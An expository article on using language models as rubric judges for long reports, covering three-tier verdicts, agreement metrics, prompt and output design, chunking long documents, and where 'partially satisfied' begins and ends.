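# Language models as judges of long documents: grading rubric criteria as not, partially or fully satisfied

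## What is a rubric judge, and what do its three verdicts mean?

A rubric judge is a large language model prompted to grade a document against a rubric, which is a fixed list of requirements called criteria. The prompt contains the document, one or more of the criteria, and instructions for deciding how far the document meets them. For each criterion, the model returns a label called a verdict, usually with a short explanation. In many set-ups it also copies out a passage of the document as support, called an evidence quote. On a three-tier scale, the verdict is not satisfied, partially satisfied or fully satisfied. A binary scale has only satisfied and not satisfied.

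People use such judges mainly because long documents are expensive to grade. AI systems now write research reports thousands of words long, and an expert who checks one against two or three dozen criteria has to search the whole text repeatedly. A model can do the same searches at much lower cost.

### Criteria, overall marks and comparisons

Most early model judges used simpler formats. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, gives sample prompts for the common ones. In pointwise scoring, the model gives a single text one overall score, for instance from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question. In another format, it rates a text against a reference answer.

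A writer learns little about what to fix from an overall mark of 6 out of 10, because the same mark can come from a missing section, a factual error or clumsy prose. A comparison shows which of two texts is better, although both may be poor. Grading against criteria gives a separate verdict on each requirement and needs no model answer. But someone has to write the criteria first, and the score can only reflect qualities that the criteria mention.

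Long before language models existed, educational researchers distinguished holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which split quality into parts that the grader scores separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make analytic rubrics the default in *Autorubric*, a software framework for model judges. They argue that separate scoring lowers the risk that one quality affects the grade for another, and that it lets researchers find out which criteria a judge grades unreliably. Separate scoring also shows the writer what to fix.

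*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, adds a finer-grained type of rubric called atomic. Each atomic criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the grader decides only whether something is present, not how much of it there is. The three-tier judge falls between the survey's categories, because its criteria can be almost as narrow as atomic ones but its middle verdict requires a judgment of degree.

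### What a rubric contains

A general rubric lists qualities that any document of a certain kind should have, such as clear organisation or sound use of evidence. A task-specific rubric names the content that one assignment calls for, with criteria such as "the report compares the costs of treatment A and treatment B". Task-specific criteria take more work to write, but the work appears to be worthwhile. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that model judges were better at telling good responses from bad ones when they used human-written rubrics for individual queries than when they used coarser rubrics or none.

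Criteria rarely matter equally, so many rubrics give each one a numerical weight. Some rubrics also separate mandatory criteria, which a document must meet to be adequate, from optional ones, which distinguish a strong document from an adequate one.

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, such as an unsupported claim or a digression, and the document loses points if it has that fault. *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 research tasks from the AI search company Perplexity, has 3,934 criteria, of which 415 describe faults. The penalties are usually 10 to 25 points outside medicine, but reach 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. No criterion earns more than 20 points, so one such error can cancel the points earned on many others.

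Criteria that describe an error reverse the usual meaning of the verdicts. If a criterion reads "the report recommends a dose above the licensed maximum", then "fully satisfied" means the report contains that error.

### The three verdicts

Suppose a hospital committee commissions a report on two treatments for an illness, and one rubric criterion is "The report compares the costs of treatment A and treatment B." Three versions of the report would receive three different verdicts.

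| Verdict | Usual score | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Not satisfied | 0 | A discussion of how well both treatments work, with no costs |
| Partially satisfied | 0.5 | The cost of treatment A, with nothing on the cost of treatment B |
| Fully satisfied | 1 | The cost of each treatment and a statement of which costs more |

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a judge prompt that defines the labels in similar terms. A document fully satisfies a criterion when all the required elements are present, well developed and suitably detailed. It partially satisfies the criterion when some elements are present but the treatment is incomplete, shallow or lacking in important aspects. It does not satisfy the criterion when key elements are missing, incorrect or inadequately addressed. The prompt restricts the model to judging what the document explicitly contains.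 If the hospital report gives the cost of treatment A but not treatment B, the verdict is "partially satisfied", even if a reader could easily look up the missing cost.

Each verdict applies to only one criterion. The report that omits treatment B's cost may still be excellent on side effects, which the judge would grade under a separate criterion.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders on the same documents. They commonly use four measures, which are not interchangeable.

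Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two graders give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can easily make a grader look more accurate than they are. If a set of reports satisfies nearly every criterion, a grader who marks everything "fully satisfied" without reading the reports will agree with a careful grader most of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce, given how often each grader uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction can be large. In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade AI-written research reports on a binary scale. Raw agreement was 78.5%, but kappa was only 0.53.

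Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally. That seems wrong for a three-tier scale, since confusing "not satisfied" with "fully satisfied" is a worse mistake than confusing either with "partially satisfied". Quadratic weighted kappa counts a two-step disagreement four times as heavily as a one-step disagreement. A judge that is often off by one step can therefore have modest raw agreement but a respectable weighted kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch use quadratic weighted kappa for ordered labels and ordinary kappa for binary ones.

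Macro F1 is the average of a judge's F1 scores on the individual labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each F1 score treats the human verdicts as correct. For "partially satisfied", it combines the share of the judge's "partially satisfied" verdicts that the human grader agrees with and the share of the human's "partially satisfied" verdicts that the judge finds. The score is high only if both shares are high. A judge that never recognises partial satisfaction therefore gets a much lower macro F1, even if partial cases are few.

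### From exam marking to model judges

Rubrics come from education, where teachers and examiners use them to turn a general sense of quality into standards that different markers can apply in the same way. Chen and colleagues see grading model output with rubrics as an extension of that practice to a new kind of text and a new kind of marker.

Rubric judges have a second origin in research on search engines. In 2003 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), needed a way to grade free-form answers to questions. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) quotes Ellen Voorhees's description of the procedure at the time. An assessor listed the facts relevant to the question, known as nuggets, and marked as "vital" those that a good answer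 had to include. The assessor then recorded whether each fact appeared in each answer. This was already a task-specific rubric with mandatory criteria, though the assessor could give each fact only a yes or a no.

Model judges became common in 2023, when GPT-4 made them practical. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential early paper, prompted models to compare two chatbot answers or to score a single answer from 1 to 10. These judges had instructions about what to consider, but no list of separate requirements for each question.

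The three-label version of fact grading appeared at TREC in 2024. Systems answered 301 questions in up to 400 words each, using retrieved web passages. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers gave GPT-4o an answer with at most ten facts at a time, and the model labelled each fact as supported, partially supported or not supported by the answer. NIST's human assessors used the same labels. One question was about African rulers' role in the Atlantic slave trade, and one of the facts was that they exchanged slaves for firearms. The graded answer mentioned guns among the goods the rulers received. GPT-4o chose "partially supported", though another reader might well have given full credit. The main TREC score gave no credit for partial support.

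A companion evaluation, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), applied three similar labels to citations. The grader decided whether a cited passage supported the sentence citing it, which is a different task from deciding whether a document meets a requirement.

From 2025, large sets of task-specific rubrics became central to model evaluation. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. Three verdicts are not standard, however. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges use rubrics, notes that HealthBench's verdicts are binary, and *DRACO*'s are too. *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, by Tran, McCarthy and colleagues, presents several judges that students built for a university course in spring 2026, and these include both conventions. One prompt has the model give 2, 1 or 0 points according to whether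 retrieved documents answer a question fully, partially or not at all. Another uses a five-item checklist and tells the model to give no credit for partial matches.

### ResearchRubrics

The fullest example of a three-tier rubric for long documents is ResearchRubrics, a benchmark that Sharma and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, released in November 2025. It tests "deep research" agents, AI systems that search the web over many steps and write a report on what they find. It has 101 research requests, each with its own rubric of 20 to 43 criteria, and 2,593 criteria in all. The requests cover technical documentation, historical analysis, business plans and everyday consumer questions, among other topics.

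People wrote all the criteria, with no drafts from a language model. One expert proposed a request and a rubric, a second revised them with the first until both were content, and a third did an independent final review. The work took more than 2,800 hours. The experts had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, were skilled at designing tasks, and worked on subjects they knew, but they were not specialists in each topic. HealthBench set a stricter standard for expertise by using physicians.

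The criteria fall into six categories. One covers what the request explicitly asks for, and another covers what a well-informed reader would expect anyway, such as side effects in an explanation of a medical treatment. The other four cover synthesis of information, use of references, quality of communication, and adherence to instructions about format or content.

Each criterion has a weight from -5 to +5. Criteria at +4 or +5 are mandatory, and a report that fails one is fundamentally flawed. Weights of -4 and -5 mark errors serious enough to make a report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Criteria from -3 to +3 are optional and range from useful extra detail to minor lapses of style. The judge uses the same three verdicts for merits and faults, and the weight determines how each verdict affects the score.

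Sharma and colleagues applied the rubrics to 303 reports from the research agents of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,800 words, OpenAI's about 6,300 and Google's about 7,500. Nine human annotators supplied verdicts to compare with those of three judge models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers also converted the grades to a binary scale by counting every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". Merging the middle label with either neighbour is called collapsing, and it allows the two scales to be compared on the same reports.

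### A checklist for business documents

Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues (2026) used the same three verdicts in a more routine setting. *W-RAG* studies how to choose source material for a model that drafts company documents. They wrote 100 briefs for policies, product launches, merger reviews and academic programmes. GPT-4.1 produced the drafts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded them for completeness against a checklist, using the labels full, partial and none.

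Practitioners who write such documents helped to draw up one checklist for each type of document. The checklists fall between a general and a task-specific rubric, because the same requirements apply to every policy, whatever its subject. The published sample for policies has 11 items worth 25 points, and none of them describes a fault. A clearly defined scope, a governance structure and assigned responsibilities earn 3 points each, while a schedule for reviewing the policy earns 1. Partial satisfaction earns half the points for an item. The paper's main text instead describes about 12 requirements, each scored 0, 1 or 2, but partial satisfaction still earns half the points.

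Two people then checked the model's grades, and their instructions allowed only yes or no. An item counted as a no if the draft covered it insufficiently or left it out. Their check could therefore test whether the judge correctly identified adequate coverage, but not whether a person would have awarded "partial" in the same places.

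## How does the judge get from a long document to a verdict?

A rubric judge is a program that calls a language model. The program converts the document to plain text and builds a prompt around it. The model answers in a fixed format, and the program extracts the verdict from that answer. Any of these steps can introduce errors. For instance, if the program loses a table of costs while converting a PDF, even a perfect model will find that the report gives no costs.

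### Preparing the document

A PDF records each character's position on the page, but the reading order can't always be recovered from those positions. Sharma and colleagues converted the research agents' PDF reports to Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, lists and tables with simple symbols. Conversion can scramble a table's columns, drop a chart or insert a page number mid-sentence. Comparing a few converted documents with the originals before grading is useful because the judge usually cannot detect what the conversion lost. Criteria about charts or page layout require page images or a human grader.

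Numbering the passages lets the judge cite "passage 14" and lets a program look that passage up. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this in a related task, in which the judge looked for errors in a text by comparing it with its source. With the source's sentences numbered and a citation required for each reported error, the average number of false reports fell from 3.36 to 2.88. The gain is modest, and it may be larger or smaller for a rubric judge, where the numbered text is the one under review.

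### Building the prompt

The prompt has five parts: the writer's task, the document, the criterion, the verdict definitions and the answer format. A prompt for the hospital report might read as follows.

```
Decide how far the report below meets one requirement.
Judge only what the report contains.

TASK THE REPORT ANSWERS
Help a hospital committee choose between treatment A and treatment B.

REPORT
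P1: Both treatments shorten the illness by about a week.
P2: A course of treatment A costs £1,200 per patient.
P3: Treatment B causes fewer side effects, mostly mild nausea.
(further passages)

REQUIREMENT C7
The report compares the costs of treatment A and treatment B.

The judge gives one of four verdicts on each requirement. A requirement is fully satisfied if the report contains everything it asks for, partially satisfied if the report contains some of this but part is missing or thin, and not satisfied if the report contains none of it or gets it wrong. The judge answers "cannot assess" if text needed for the decision is missing or unreadable.

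ANSWER
Return one JSON object with the fields criterion, evidence_passage,
evidence_quote, reason and verdict, in that order.
```

Prompts used in practice are longer, mainly because they include rules for cases on which graders would otherwise disagree. The prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule that an answer does not have to mention every example a criterion lists after "such as". Another rule is that "true" means the fault is present when a criterion describes a fault.

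A criterion is harder to grade when the document only implies the relevant content. Rao and Callison-Burch tell the judge that context or logical implication can satisfy a criterion, whereas Sharma and colleagues restrict the judge to what the document explicitly contains. Suppose the hospital report says that treatment A costs £1,200, twice as much as treatment B. Under the first rule, the report counts as giving both costs. Under the second, a judge could reasonably return "partially satisfied", since the report never states a figure for treatment B.

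Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how much the strictness of the wording matters. They assembled 2,458 cases, each pairing a criterion with either an AI-written research report or a log of an AI agent writing software. People labeled each criterion as satisfied or not. The researchers scored judges by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on satisfied criteria with the success rate on unsatisfied ones, so random guessing scores 50.

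Peng and colleagues gave six judge models two other prompts on a fifth of these cases. The strict prompt demanded explicit and complete coverage, while the flexible one accepted equivalent wording. On research reports, results ranged from 4.0 points below the standard prompt to 2.4 above it. On software logs, with the strict prompt alone, one model lost 9.2 points and another gained 11.8. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but the model that lost 9.2 points, Kimi K2.6, was the strongest of the six on the logs. A stricter prompt therefore doesn't reliably make grading more accurate, and its effect has to be tested on the model that will do the grading.

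### Reading the answer

JSON is a text format that stores each piece of information under a named field, which makes it easy for a program to read. If the hospital report says nothing more about costs, the judge should return something like this:

```
{
  "criterion": "C7",
  "evidence_passage": "P2",
  "evidence_quote": "A course of treatment A costs £1,200 per patient.",
  "reason": "The report gives a cost for treatment A but none for
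             treatment B, so it does not compare them.",
  "verdict": "partially_satisfied"
}
```

The program then checks that the answer is valid JSON, uses a permitted verdict label and names the right criterion. It can also search the document for the quotation, although a genuine quotation may still fail to support the verdict. When a prompt contains several criteria, each verdict should repeat its criterion's identifier. Otherwise, if the model skips a criterion, every later verdict can be matched to the wrong one.

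When a response fails a check, the program usually asks the model again. EvalScope, a software package that includes the benchmark of Sharma and colleagues, tries each request up to three times. Recent models seem to make few formatting errors. In *SAGE*, Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues (2026) sent 2,974 requests to a Qwen model for a system that drafts grant reviews. Every request produced a usable answer, and they recorded only one retry. Their program repairs faulty JSON syntax but does not fill in an empty evidence field, so a human reviewer can see that the model found no support.

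If every attempt to get a verdict fails, the program should mark the verdict as missing and pass the case to a person. Recording "not satisfied" would penalize the document for a software fault, and a random verdict would be unfair to the writer. Random labels do make sense in a test of judges. Peng and colleagues assigned them and kept the failed cases in the total, which stops a judge from improving its score by failing to answer difficult cases.

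### One call for each judge and criterion

*Autorubric*, the framework by Rao and Callison-Burch, makes a separate call for every combination of judge and criterion, so three judges and 26 criteria require 78 calls. The calls run in parallel, and none includes the verdict from any other call.

The framework also shuffles the order in which a prompt lists the labels, because some models favour options in certain positions. Each label keeps the same numerical value wherever it appears in the list. When several judges grade the same criterion, the framework by default averages their values if the scale is ordered and takes a majority vote if the criterion is binary. On an ordered scale, two votes for "fully satisfied" and one for "partially satisfied" would give 0.83.

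A panel of models is not always more accurate than its best member. Rao and Callison-Burch combined Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.1 8B in a test on artificial chatbot conversations. The other two models were much weaker than Gemini 3 Flash, so the panel chose the correct label in only 57.1% of cases, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone.

A drawback of using a separate call for each criterion is that every call includes the whole document. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, Google's research reports averaged about 12,150 tokens (words or fragments of words), so grading one report on 26 criteria means processing roughly 316,000 tokens per judge. Many providers charge less for the repeated opening of a prompt, so placing the document before the criterion can reduce the cost.

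Separate calls can also leave the judge without information it needs. Rao and Callison-Burch tested *Autorubric* on chemistry exam answers of about 120 words each. One question had a criterion for fully explaining a piece of reasoning and another, worth half as many points, for partially explaining it. In one run, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human grader on only 5 of 32 verdicts for the "partial" criterion, and kappa was -0.385, well below chance. The judge gave credit where the human had not, probably because the human used the second criterion only for students who had missed the first. A judge that sees the second criterion alone isn't given this rule, and a full explanation does contain a partial one. A three-tier criterion avoids the problem by covering both levels in a single verdict.

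### Explanation first or verdict first

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so what it writes before the verdict can influence the verdict. In the hospital example, the quotation and the reason come first so that the model will look at the evidence before it decides.

Zhang and colleagues compared four formats for a judge's output. In the standard format, the judge gave an explanation and then answered "true" or "false". In the others, it gave a verdict followed by an explanation, a verdict alone, or a score from 0 to 10. Two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, graded answers to medical and scientific questions against task-specific criteria. Two small models had written the answers, which made eight combinations of judge, writer and subject. Three larger models provided the reference labels by majority vote, or by average score for the 0-to-10 format.

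Putting the verdict before the explanation gave the highest accuracy of the three true-or-false formats in five of the eight combinations. The judges also missed fewer satisfied criteria this way than when they explained first, but they accepted more unsatisfied ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that explains first may write a faulty explanation and then base a wrong verdict on it.

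In seven of the eight combinations, a larger model also found that explanations fitted their verdicts better when the verdict came first. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can write an explanation to match a verdict it has already given. Verdicts were most repeatable when the model gave no explanation, but human reviewers then had no explanation to inspect.

Using 0-to-10 scores instead of "true" or "false" verdicts lowered accuracy in all four combinations with GPT-OSS-20B and raised it in three of the four with Qwen2.5-3B. The accuracy figures are not fully comparable, since a score one point away from the reference counted as 90% correct, whereas a wrong "true" or "false" received no credit. When Zhang and colleagues trained other models on the judges' output, scores produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, apparently because they distinguished between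 answers that would have tied under a yes-or-no verdict. A middle verdict might bring a smaller version of the same benefit, but the study did not test a three-tier scale.

These results come from small judges, short answers and labels produced by other models. They justify trying both orders with a given judge, but they are not enough to show which order works better for long reports. The order may matter less for models with extended reasoning, which work through a problem before they start writing the answer.

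Because the format affects the verdicts, scores from the same benchmark may not be comparable if they use different formats. Sharma and colleagues used three verdicts in their ResearchRubrics paper, but the benchmark's public grader uses only two. EvalScope follows the public grader, and its documentation warns against comparing its results directly with the paper's three-tier scores. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, also scores ResearchRubrics with binary verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but uses five levels for another benchmark.

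The binary scores in the original paper also differ, because they come from collapsing three-tier verdicts. A judge that has to choose between yes and no from the start may use a different threshold for yes.

### Examples, reference answers and extended reasoning

A prompt can include worked examples, which are documents a person has already graded on the same criterion. *Autorubric* tries to choose examples with a balanced mix of verdicts, because a judge shown four passes and one failure may treat a pass as the likelier verdict.

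The chemistry test measured the effect of examples on 819 verdicts. The answers came from a set of 1,240 that human graders had marked against 27 binary criteria, and the examples came from a separate part of the data. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the graders on 78.0% of the verdicts without examples and 80.7% with five. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. Rao and Callison-Burch do not claim that the gain is statistically significant, because several verdicts concern the same student's answer, so they are not independent. In a separate run, accuracy rose from 77.2% with no examples to 80.0% with five and 80.8% with twenty, so most of the gain came from the first five.

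For comparison, GPT-4 scored 70.9% on this task in 2024 when given no examples, and a much smaller model trained specifically on these exam questions scored 86.8%.

Worked examples add few tokens when the answers are 120 words long, but five worked examples of research reports could add more than 60,000 tokens to every call. Sharma and colleagues tried a shorter alternative, adding a few brief examples to the criterion itself, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. This raised macro F1 against human graders by 0.01 to 0.04, with both binary and three-tier verdicts. When a language model rewrote the criteria to add its own qualifications and examples, macro F1 fell by 0.15 to 0.22. Sharma and colleagues suspect the rewriting changed what the criteria meant or emphasised.

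The judge can also be given a reference answer. This can help when a question has one correct answer, but open-ended tasks allow many good answers. Kumar and colleagues found that a correct reference summary could mislead a judge looking for errors in news summaries. Giving the judge the original article improved its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding the reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. In rubric grading, the criteria already state what a good document should contain, and *Autorubric* uses no reference answer by default.

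The evidence on extended reasoning is less clear. Rao and Callison-Burch describe earlier findings as mixed and treat the amount of reasoning as a setting to tune. Peng and colleagues ran most of their judges with reasoning on, often at the highest level available, and did not test the same judges without it. Their accuracy figures therefore mostly describe judges run at expensive settings.

### When the judge cannot tell

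A judge sometimes can't tell whether a report satisfies a criterion because the evidence is missing or unreadable. The report may refer to a cost table in an appendix that nobody supplied, or conversion to text may have turned the table into a string of loose numbers. A judge with only three labels still has to pick one, and it may choose "partially satisfied" as an apparent compromise. That label would then fail to distinguish a report that compares half the costs from one whose costs the judge could not read.

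*Autorubric* has a separate label, "cannot assess", for missing attachments, garbled text and similar cases. The prompt includes instructions to use it rarely. A document that omits the required content has not satisfied the criterion. For criteria with several ordered labels, the prompt also includes an instruction not to choose a middle option out of uncertainty. By default, the program leaves a criterion marked "cannot assess" out of the score, but users can have it count as zero, as a failure or as partial credit.

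A judge cannot consistently apply a criterion that is ambiguous or impossible to verify. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they collected for these reasons, including one that required "the most up-to-date information" without specifying a date. It is better to rewrite such a criterion before grading than to let the judge mark it "cannot assess" on every document.

### Fitting a long document into the judge

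Sharma and colleagues write that research agents produce between 5,000 and more than 50,000 tokens. The 303 reports they graded were at the lower end of that range. The longest had 30,233 tokens, which current models can read in a single call.

Having the judge read the whole document is the safest option when possible, especially for negative verdicts. The judge must check everything before returning "not satisfied", whereas it can return "fully satisfied" once it finds the right passage. The alternative is retrieval, where a search program selects the passages most similar to the criterion and the judge sees only those. If the cost of treatment B appears in an appendix under "price per course", the search may miss it. The judge will then wrongly mark the report down, and nothing in its explanation will show that the search missed a passage.

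EvalScope handles documents too long for one call with a procedure from the official ResearchRubrics grader. It splits any document above an estimated 150,000 tokens into chunks of up to 100,000. The judge extracts evidence relevant to the criterion from each chunk, and a final step combines the evidence into one verdict. None of the 303 reports would have come close to the 150,000-token threshold.

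The order of those steps is important. Collecting a verdict on each chunk and then combining them can produce a badly wrong final verdict, though it would be simpler. For example, two long reports might each be divided into two chunks and graded on the cost comparison.

| | First chunk | Second chunk | Verdicts on the chunks | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | Treatment A costs £1,200 | Treatment B costs £600 and is the cheaper option | Partial, partial | Fully satisfied |
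| Report 2 | Treatment A costs £1,200 | A summary repeats that treatment A costs £1,200 | Partial, partial | Partially satisfied |

Both reports receive two partial verdicts, so no rule for combining verdicts can grade both correctly. Averaging the verdicts or taking the higher one grades Report 1 too low. Counting two partial verdicts as a full one gives Report 2 credit for a comparison it never makes. The final step therefore needs the extracted passages, which show the difference between the reports.

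Grading each chunk separately can also pass a report that should fail. If a report should make no more than three recommendations and each chunk contains two, every chunk passes even though the report exceeds the limit. Extracting evidence first solves this problem too, if the judge extracts every recommendation.

### A fixed map from criteria to evidence

Grant applications pose a similar problem, because the evidence is spread across forms, budgets, letters and attachments. Varapaev and colleagues divided a funder's rubric into 8 criteria, 37 subcriteria and 228 specific checks, and decided in advance which parts of an application should contain the evidence for each subcriterion. Their system gives the model those parts instead of the whole application or the results of a search. If an attachment is missing, the system notes this in the prompt. It also records which text it supplied, so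 a reviewer can tell whether the model misread a passage or never received it.

For each check, the model fills in a typed record with set fields, such as the score, evidence, weaknesses, a recommendation and the model's confidence. In one made-up example, the check is whether costs are linked to the planned activities. In the evidence field, the model writes that the budget lists staff and materials but does not justify the unit costs. The judgement is "partially supported", and the recommendation is to ask the applicant for the missing explanation, which gives the applicant something specific to fix. A reviewer can then confirm, dispute or edit the record.

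Agreement with human reviewers was only fair. Against 105 reviews from the original competition for 35 applications, quadratic weighted kappa was 0.29, and the system's scores averaged 0.57 points higher than the reviewers' on a five-point scale. In a second round, kappa rose to 0.58. A simpler system, which used one prompt per criterion and also differed in its material and configuration, reached 0.33. The 0.29 is the better guide to independent agreement, because the second-round reviewers had read the system's drafts before scoring, and the drafts may have swayed them.

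Varapaev and colleagues also used a language model to compare 1,584 statements in the drafts with the second-round reviewers' comments. The comments confirmed 51.2% of the statements, disputed 18.6% and did not address the rest. When the researchers read disputed passages themselves, they found arithmetic errors, evidence that belonged to another criterion, and too much credit for what applicants intended to do. In some cases, the text selected for a check left out a relevant attachment. A fixed map is more predictable than a search, but it misses evidence that applicants put in unexpected places.

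### Do judges get worse as documents get longer?

Judges in the study by Peng and colleagues did worse on the software logs, which averaged 49,400 tokens, than on the research reports, which averaged 7,100. The table shows balanced accuracy for four of the 18 judges, tested in spring 2026, and for the human annotators.

| Grader | Research reports | Software logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
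| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because the reference labels came from resolving disagreements between these same annotators. Even so, people also did worse on the logs than on the reports. The logs differ from the reports in content as well as length. They record failed attempts, corrections and the use of software tools, and a judge may have to follow a long sequence of events to decide whether an agent obeyed a rule. The table therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of these other differences. A better test would put the same evidence in shorter and longer versions of one document.

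The size of the decline varies widely between models. GPT-5.4 lost 2 points and Qwen3.5-9B lost more than 16, although their scores on the reports were only about 3 points apart. A small model that performs well on short documents may be a poor choice for long ones.

Long material also makes it riskier to check several criteria at once to save money. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into one call, every judge they tested lost accuracy on the software logs, often by 10 points or more. On the research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions.

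### What the judge needs besides the document

A judge can read a whole report and still be unable to tell whether it is true. Kumar and colleagues studied this limit on seven public benchmarks by changing only the material that the judge received. In one case, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also received the passages, it identified a price range in one of them.

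Judges were also more accurate with the source material on a benchmark of sentences and claims with human labels. Three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Supplying the source improved accuracy far more than paying for a better model, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

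More material did not always help the judge. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, it kept 98% of its ability to find errors, while placing the true source among ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document was worse, raising the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Stating the requirements that the text had to meet reduced false complaints the most, which is encouraging for rubric grading because a rubric states those requirements.

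Kumar and colleagues wrote down detailed predictions before their experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, the results went in the expected direction for 50 but reached the threshold they had set for only 32. The size of these effects is therefore less certain than their direction. The tasks also involved finding errors rather than giving rubric verdicts.

The finding still matters for criteria about accuracy. A judge given only the hospital report cannot reliably apply the criterion "The report gives the correct cost of treatment A". The rubric writer can put the figure in the criterion, as in "The report states that a course of treatment A costs about £1,200", or the prompt can include the relevant lines of the hospital's price list. Otherwise, the judge has to rely on what it learned about the price in training, which may be out of date or apply to a different hospital.

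## Where does "partially satisfied" begin and end?

"Partially satisfied" is the hardest verdict to define because it has a boundary on each side. The judge must decide how much relevant content a document needs to get any credit, and how much it can leave out and still get full credit.

The definitions in a prompt can leave it unclear where "partially satisfied" begins and ends. Sharma and colleagues define a report that lacks "key elements" as not satisfying a criterion, and one that lacks "important aspects" as partially satisfying it. If a criterion asks a hospital report to compare the costs of treatments A and B, a report that gives only the cost of A fits both descriptions. "Partially satisfied" is the more natural reading, but a judge could defend either. Full satisfaction requires suitable detail, and the judge has to guess how much detail is suitable for a comparison of two prices.

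Human examiners also have difficulty separating adjacent grades. The regulation for grading Thai bar exam essays has eight tiers, which combine the correctness of an answer with the quality of its reasoning. According to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), the regulation has no wording that separates "somewhat acceptable" reasoning from "acceptable" reasoning. Examiners can rely on shared experience to tell them apart, but a model judge has only its training and the prompt.

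### Four shortfalls under one label

Suppose treatment A costs £1,200 per patient and treatment B costs £600. The criterion is still "The report compares the costs of treatment A and treatment B." A judge might mark any of these four reports "partially satisfied", although they have different faults.

| Shortfall | What the report contains | Suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A part is missing | Treatment A costs £1,200, with nothing on the cost of treatment B | Partially satisfied |
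| The point is vague | Treatment A is "considerably more expensive", with no figures | Partially satisfied |
| The point contains an error | Treatment A costs £1,200 and treatment B costs £2,600, so A is cheaper | Not satisfied |
| The report contradicts itself | One chapter gives the correct costs, but the summary recommends A as the cheaper option | Not satisfied |

A missing part is the easiest shortfall to recognise, because the judge can count the parts. But "partially satisfied" still covers a wide range. If a criterion asks for five kinds of cost, a report with one of them and a report with four both partially satisfy it. In the 0-to-10 prompt that Zhang and colleagues tested, every score from 1 to 9 also means partial satisfaction, but the judge can use the score to indicate how much is there.

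Vagueness is harder to judge, because the criterion may not state how precise the report has to be. "Considerably more expensive" compares costs, so one grader could reasonably give it full credit while another insists on figures. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by putting worked cases in the judge's prompt. Its benchmark, GAMUT, tests how completely AI models answer everyday questions about photographs. If the rubric requires an engine size of 269 cubic inches, "around 270" meets the requirement and "between 250 and 300" partially meets it, because the range is correct but too wide to be useful. By the same reasoning, "about £600" would be a full answer for treatment B and "between £300 and £1,000" a partial one.

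A three-tier scale has no label meant for errors. If a wrong figure counts as "partially satisfied", a report that misleads the committee scores higher than one that leaves the figure out. If it counts as "not satisfied", the two reports score the same. GAMUT therefore has a fourth verdict, "contradicts", which scores lower than an omission. An engine size of 340 cubic inches would receive this verdict.

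Even with the extra label, the boundary is not entirely clear. One line of the GAMUT prompt lists "wrong specifics" under "partially meets", while another lists wrong dates and wrong people under "contradicts". For doubtful cases, the test is whether a knowledgeable reader would consider the answer materially wrong. Such a reader would accept a report that puts treatment B at £620, but would consider a figure of £2,600 materially wrong because it reverses the conclusion. The judge needs the correct price to apply this test.

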